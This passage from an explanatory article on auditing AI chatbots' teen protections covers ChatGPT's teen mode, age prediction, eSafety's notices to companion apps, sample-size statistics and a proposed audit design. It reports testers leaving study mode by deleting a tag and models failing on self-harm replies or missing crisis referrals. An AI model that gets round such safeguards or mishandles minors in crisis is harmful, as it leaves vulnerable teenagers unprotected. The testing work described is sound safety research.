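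Some of the other disputes are about what OpenAI promised. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in study mode. The Institute found that a teenager could leave study mode by deleting a short tag from the message, after which ChatGPT completed every assignment. OpenAI told Fried that it had designed Study Hours to be flexible, after consulting teenagers and education experts. A tester can confirm that teenagers are able to leave study mode, but it is up to parents and OpenAI to decide whether they should be.

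In nearly 2,000 prompts, the testers saw two break reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions that testers split across several chats, so ChatGPT seems to base the reminders on the length of a chat rather than a teenager's total time on the service.

The Institute lists several limits of its work. It tested only from the San Francisco area and left out voice, image generation and group chats. It did not calculate how often its raters agreed, so a different panel might have counted more or fewer misses. It also says OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, in which case the results would reflect both the new model and the teen mode.

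OpenAI's release dates show that this last problem is serious. On 6 August, in the middle of the first round, OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's everyday model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Luna. It released GPT-6 Astra during the second round. The results are good evidence of what teenagers' accounts received in September, but much weaker evidence that the teen mode made ChatGPT worse.

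### A 13-year-old with an adult's account

The Institute also tested the age gate, using several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. For seven days, testers used the accounts as young teenagers might, during and after school hours. They sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on topics such as middle-school homework, clubs and needing a parent's permission. They also said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies and sometimes gave the correct age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen tier.

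OpenAI replied that its age prediction uses several signals and can take up to two weeks. Seven days was therefore too short to show that the accounts would never have moved. OpenAI also said that users get some extra protection while it decides, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens. The Institute's testers saw no change in the safeguards.

OpenAI has some reason not to act on a single statement of age, since a teacher might write "I am 13" to see how the chatbot replies to a pupil. But a week of middle-school homework and repeated statements of age is much stronger evidence, and OpenAI said in December 2025 that it would default to the under-18 experience when it was unsure. It could put such an account in the teen tier at once and let an adult who objects prove their age.

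That would put more adults in the teen tier, and auditors need to count those adults too. Suppose 1,000 accounts give an adult's date of birth, but 100 belong to teenagers. The age predictor finds 90 of the teenagers and wrongly flags 5% of the 900 adults.

| | Moved to the teen tier | Left in the adult tier |
|---|---|---|
| **Teenagers** | 90 | 10 |
| **Adults** | 45 | 855 |

The predictor is right about 94.5% of the accounts, but a third of the accounts it moves belong to adults. An outsider who saw only the accuracy figure would not know this, or how long the 90 teenagers had spent in the adult tier before the predictor moved them.

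Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* asks what level of accuracy is good enough, and how people can contest a wrong result. Adults can contest one more easily because they can prove their age, but they have to give a company sensitive data to do so. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) warned that smaller AI firms might be tempted to use such data for advertising. It also called for both OpenAI and outside auditors to test the age predictor.

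Outside auditors could measure these error rates by recruiting volunteers whose ages they have confirmed, with parents' consent for the teenagers, and recording which tier each person's ordinary account ends up in. A few invented personas cannot measure the rates well, because an adult pretending to be 13 may not behave like a 13-year-old.

### Asking the companies

Using a chatbot doesn't reveal some facts, such as how many people the company employs to deal with abuse, but a regulator with legal powers can demand them. In October 2025 Australia's eSafety sent formal notices to four companion services, Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, and published their answers in March 2026.

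eSafety found that none of the four had meaningful age checks. They relied mainly on the age users gave when signing up, or on app store ratings. Only Character.AI directed users to crisis support when it detected messages about self-harm. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation, and had not tried to provoke failures in all the models they used.

These admissions are credible because companies rarely invent embarrassing answers, but reassuring answers would need more checking. The findings describe whether safeguards existed, not how often a child saw something harmful. In eSafety's separate survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 8% had used an AI companion. eSafety estimates that this represents about 200,000 children in Australia, which gives some idea of how many the gaps might affect.

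The questions seem to have prompted changes. Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia and removed chat from its under-18 version, while Chub AI withdrew from the country. Nomi promised further age checks. Chai began requiring a subscription to chat, which will keep out some children but does not verify anyone's age. New legal duties took effect in Australia at about the same time and may explain some of these changes.

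OpenAI publishes some of its test results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. In the August card, Luna scored within about 0.01 of Sol in all six under-18 categories. For GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI ran the tests with its under-18 protections in place, a setup closer to what a teenager would receive. Later cards, including OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), still include a section on under-18s.

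The August card also has results for long simulated conversations, in which a program plays a difficult user and adapts to the model's replies. These tests cover users in general. Each score is the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
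| Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

Sol failed in about one in 10 replies on self-harm, up from about one in 30 for its predecessor, a statistically significant increase. Yet its under-18 self-harm score, which came from a separate set of tests, was slightly better than its predecessor's. An outsider who saw only the under-18 score would have thought Sol was at least as safe as the older model.

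OpenAI chose difficult cases for these simulations. When it tried the model on real users, it found no matching increase in bad replies, and it said it would investigate the difference. The decline could also explain the Institute's results, since a new model that handled long conversations about self-harm worse might also have mentioned hotlines less often, with or without the teen mode.

### How many tests are enough?

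Target's perfect record on M-rated games in 2012 came from 37 visits. If its shops had sold such games to 8% of teenagers, 37 refusals in a row would still have happened about 5% of the time. Target's failure rate was therefore probably below 8%, but not necessarily zero.

If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. An outsider who runs *n* tests and sees no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

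| Independent tests, no failures | Failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 37 | 8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

A tester who finds nothing wrong in 300 replies can claim only that fewer than about 1 in 100 are bad. That is weak assurance for a service that sends teenagers millions of replies a day.

A small test can easily miss a real problem. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of replies from an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, would comply with its harassment policy, even without other safeguards. That leaves about 466 violations per million replies. A tester who drew 300 typical replies would have an 87% chance of seeing no violations, and would need about 6,400 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

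A count of zero in a very small sample proves almost nothing. If five of the Institute's accounts had been linked long enough to receive alerts and none arrived, that result would still be compatible with a system that sends 45% of the alerts it should. A parent would rightly consider that system poor, but it is very different from one that sends none.

However, a sample can be more than large enough to show that something has failed. With 201 prompts and a referral rate of 74%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 80%. The Institute wanted a referral rate of at least 95%, so more tests of the same kind would probably not have changed its verdict.

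All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. Rewordings of one question are not independent, and neither are thirty replies in one conversation, since each reply depends on what came before. For long conversations, auditors should count conversations instead of replies.

Long conversations also need their own sample. If a tester runs 290 short conversations and 10 long ones without finding a failure, the total of 300 suggests a failure rate below 1%, but the 10 long ones alone are compatible with a rate of 26%. Safeguards tend to weaken over many messages, so the combined figure would be least reliable for the teenagers who most need protection.

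Rare, severe harms need separate samples for a similar reason. If 1% of teenagers' conversations mention self-harm, a random sample of 3,000 would include about 30 that do, and good replies in all 30 would not rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%. The tester should write or collect 300 conversations on self-harm alone.

That targeted sample contains far more crises than normal traffic does, so it cannot show how often teenagers receive a bad reply in ordinary use. To estimate that, the tester has to combine the two samples. If 1% of conversations mention self-harm and ChatGPT handles 2% of those badly, about 1 conversation in 5,000 goes wrong. The results should include both this overall rate and the 1 in 50 rate for conversations that mention self-harm, since a company could otherwise quote only the lower one.

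### A design for an audit

The rating body would choose and pay the testers, as in the Gujarat pollution audits, and a second team would repeat a tenth of the tests. The first team would need child psychiatrists to decide which conversations warrant a crisis resource, and parents to judge swearing, violence and sex.

Before testing starts, the company would state in writing what each feature should do and how quickly. For ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had to disclose that alerts could take three hours and age prediction two weeks. The Institute could then have linked its accounts a day early and run its age test for a month. The tester would file its own plan at the same time, stating the number of tests and what counts as a failure for each subject.

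The samples might look like this.

| Part of the audit | Sample | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 3,000 short conversations based on normal teenage use | Misses and false refusals |
| Long conversations | 600 with at least 100 messages each | Whether any reply crossed the line, and when |
| Severe harms | 300 conversations for each kind of harm | Unsafe help and missing crisis referrals |
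| Parental alerts | 300 crisis and 300 harmless conversations, each on its own linked account | Missing, late and unnecessary alerts |
| Age gate | 1,000 teenagers and 1,000 adults of confirmed age | Each person's tier after 1, 7, 14 and 28 days |

No failures among the 600 long conversations would put the failure rate below about 0.5%. The harmless conversations in the alerts test matter because parents who get an alert about every sad song lyric will soon stop reading the alerts. If two people each reviewed all 3,000 short conversations, at five minutes per conversation, the work would take 500 hours in total. A company with a billion users can afford that, but a start-up with a few thousand could reasonably run a smaller audit and publish the wider margin of error.

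The tester would need ordinary accounts that the company cannot identify, so that it sees what a teenager sees, and inside access to find out which part of the tier caused a failure. OpenAI already allows something similar for biological risks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on versions of one model with all, some or none of the relevant safeguards switched on. With some of them off, an early version rarely refused one kind of dangerous request. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test.

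For a teen tier, the tester could run the same conversations with the separate classifiers on and off. It could also run the old model with the new teen settings and the new model with the old ones. That would have shown whether the teen mode or the change of model reduced the hotline referrals.

Annual audits would be too rare. OpenAI published system cards on five dates between 6 August and 17 November 2026, the last being its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A full audit every six months could cover the age gate and parental alerts, which do not depend only on the model. Before each new model reaches teenagers, the tester would repeat its tests of long conversations and severe harms, and rerun the reference set that detects drift. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after it first received access, so a check before release need not delay a product for months. The tester would also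 use a few undercover accounts each month to check whether the company had changed anything between these tests.

The published report should give the number of tests and failures for each subject, the margin of error, the agreement between raters, and the dates and versions tested. It should describe the worst failures without printing prompts that others could reuse. It should also report false refusals next to misses.

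The company would receive the draft, the transcripts and the account details two weeks before publication. The Institute showed OpenAI a draft and corrected errors, but gave it no control over the findings. A stronger procedure would also settle factual disputes. If the company said the tester had used the wrong settings, the second team would repeat that part with new accounts under the conditions the company described, and the report would include both results. A dispute would not delay the rest of the report.

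A company that accepts the facts but rejects the standard could have its objection printed beside the unchanged result. The entry for Study Hours would then say that teenagers can leave the mode whenever they like and that OpenAI intended this, and parents could decide whether the setting is useful to them.
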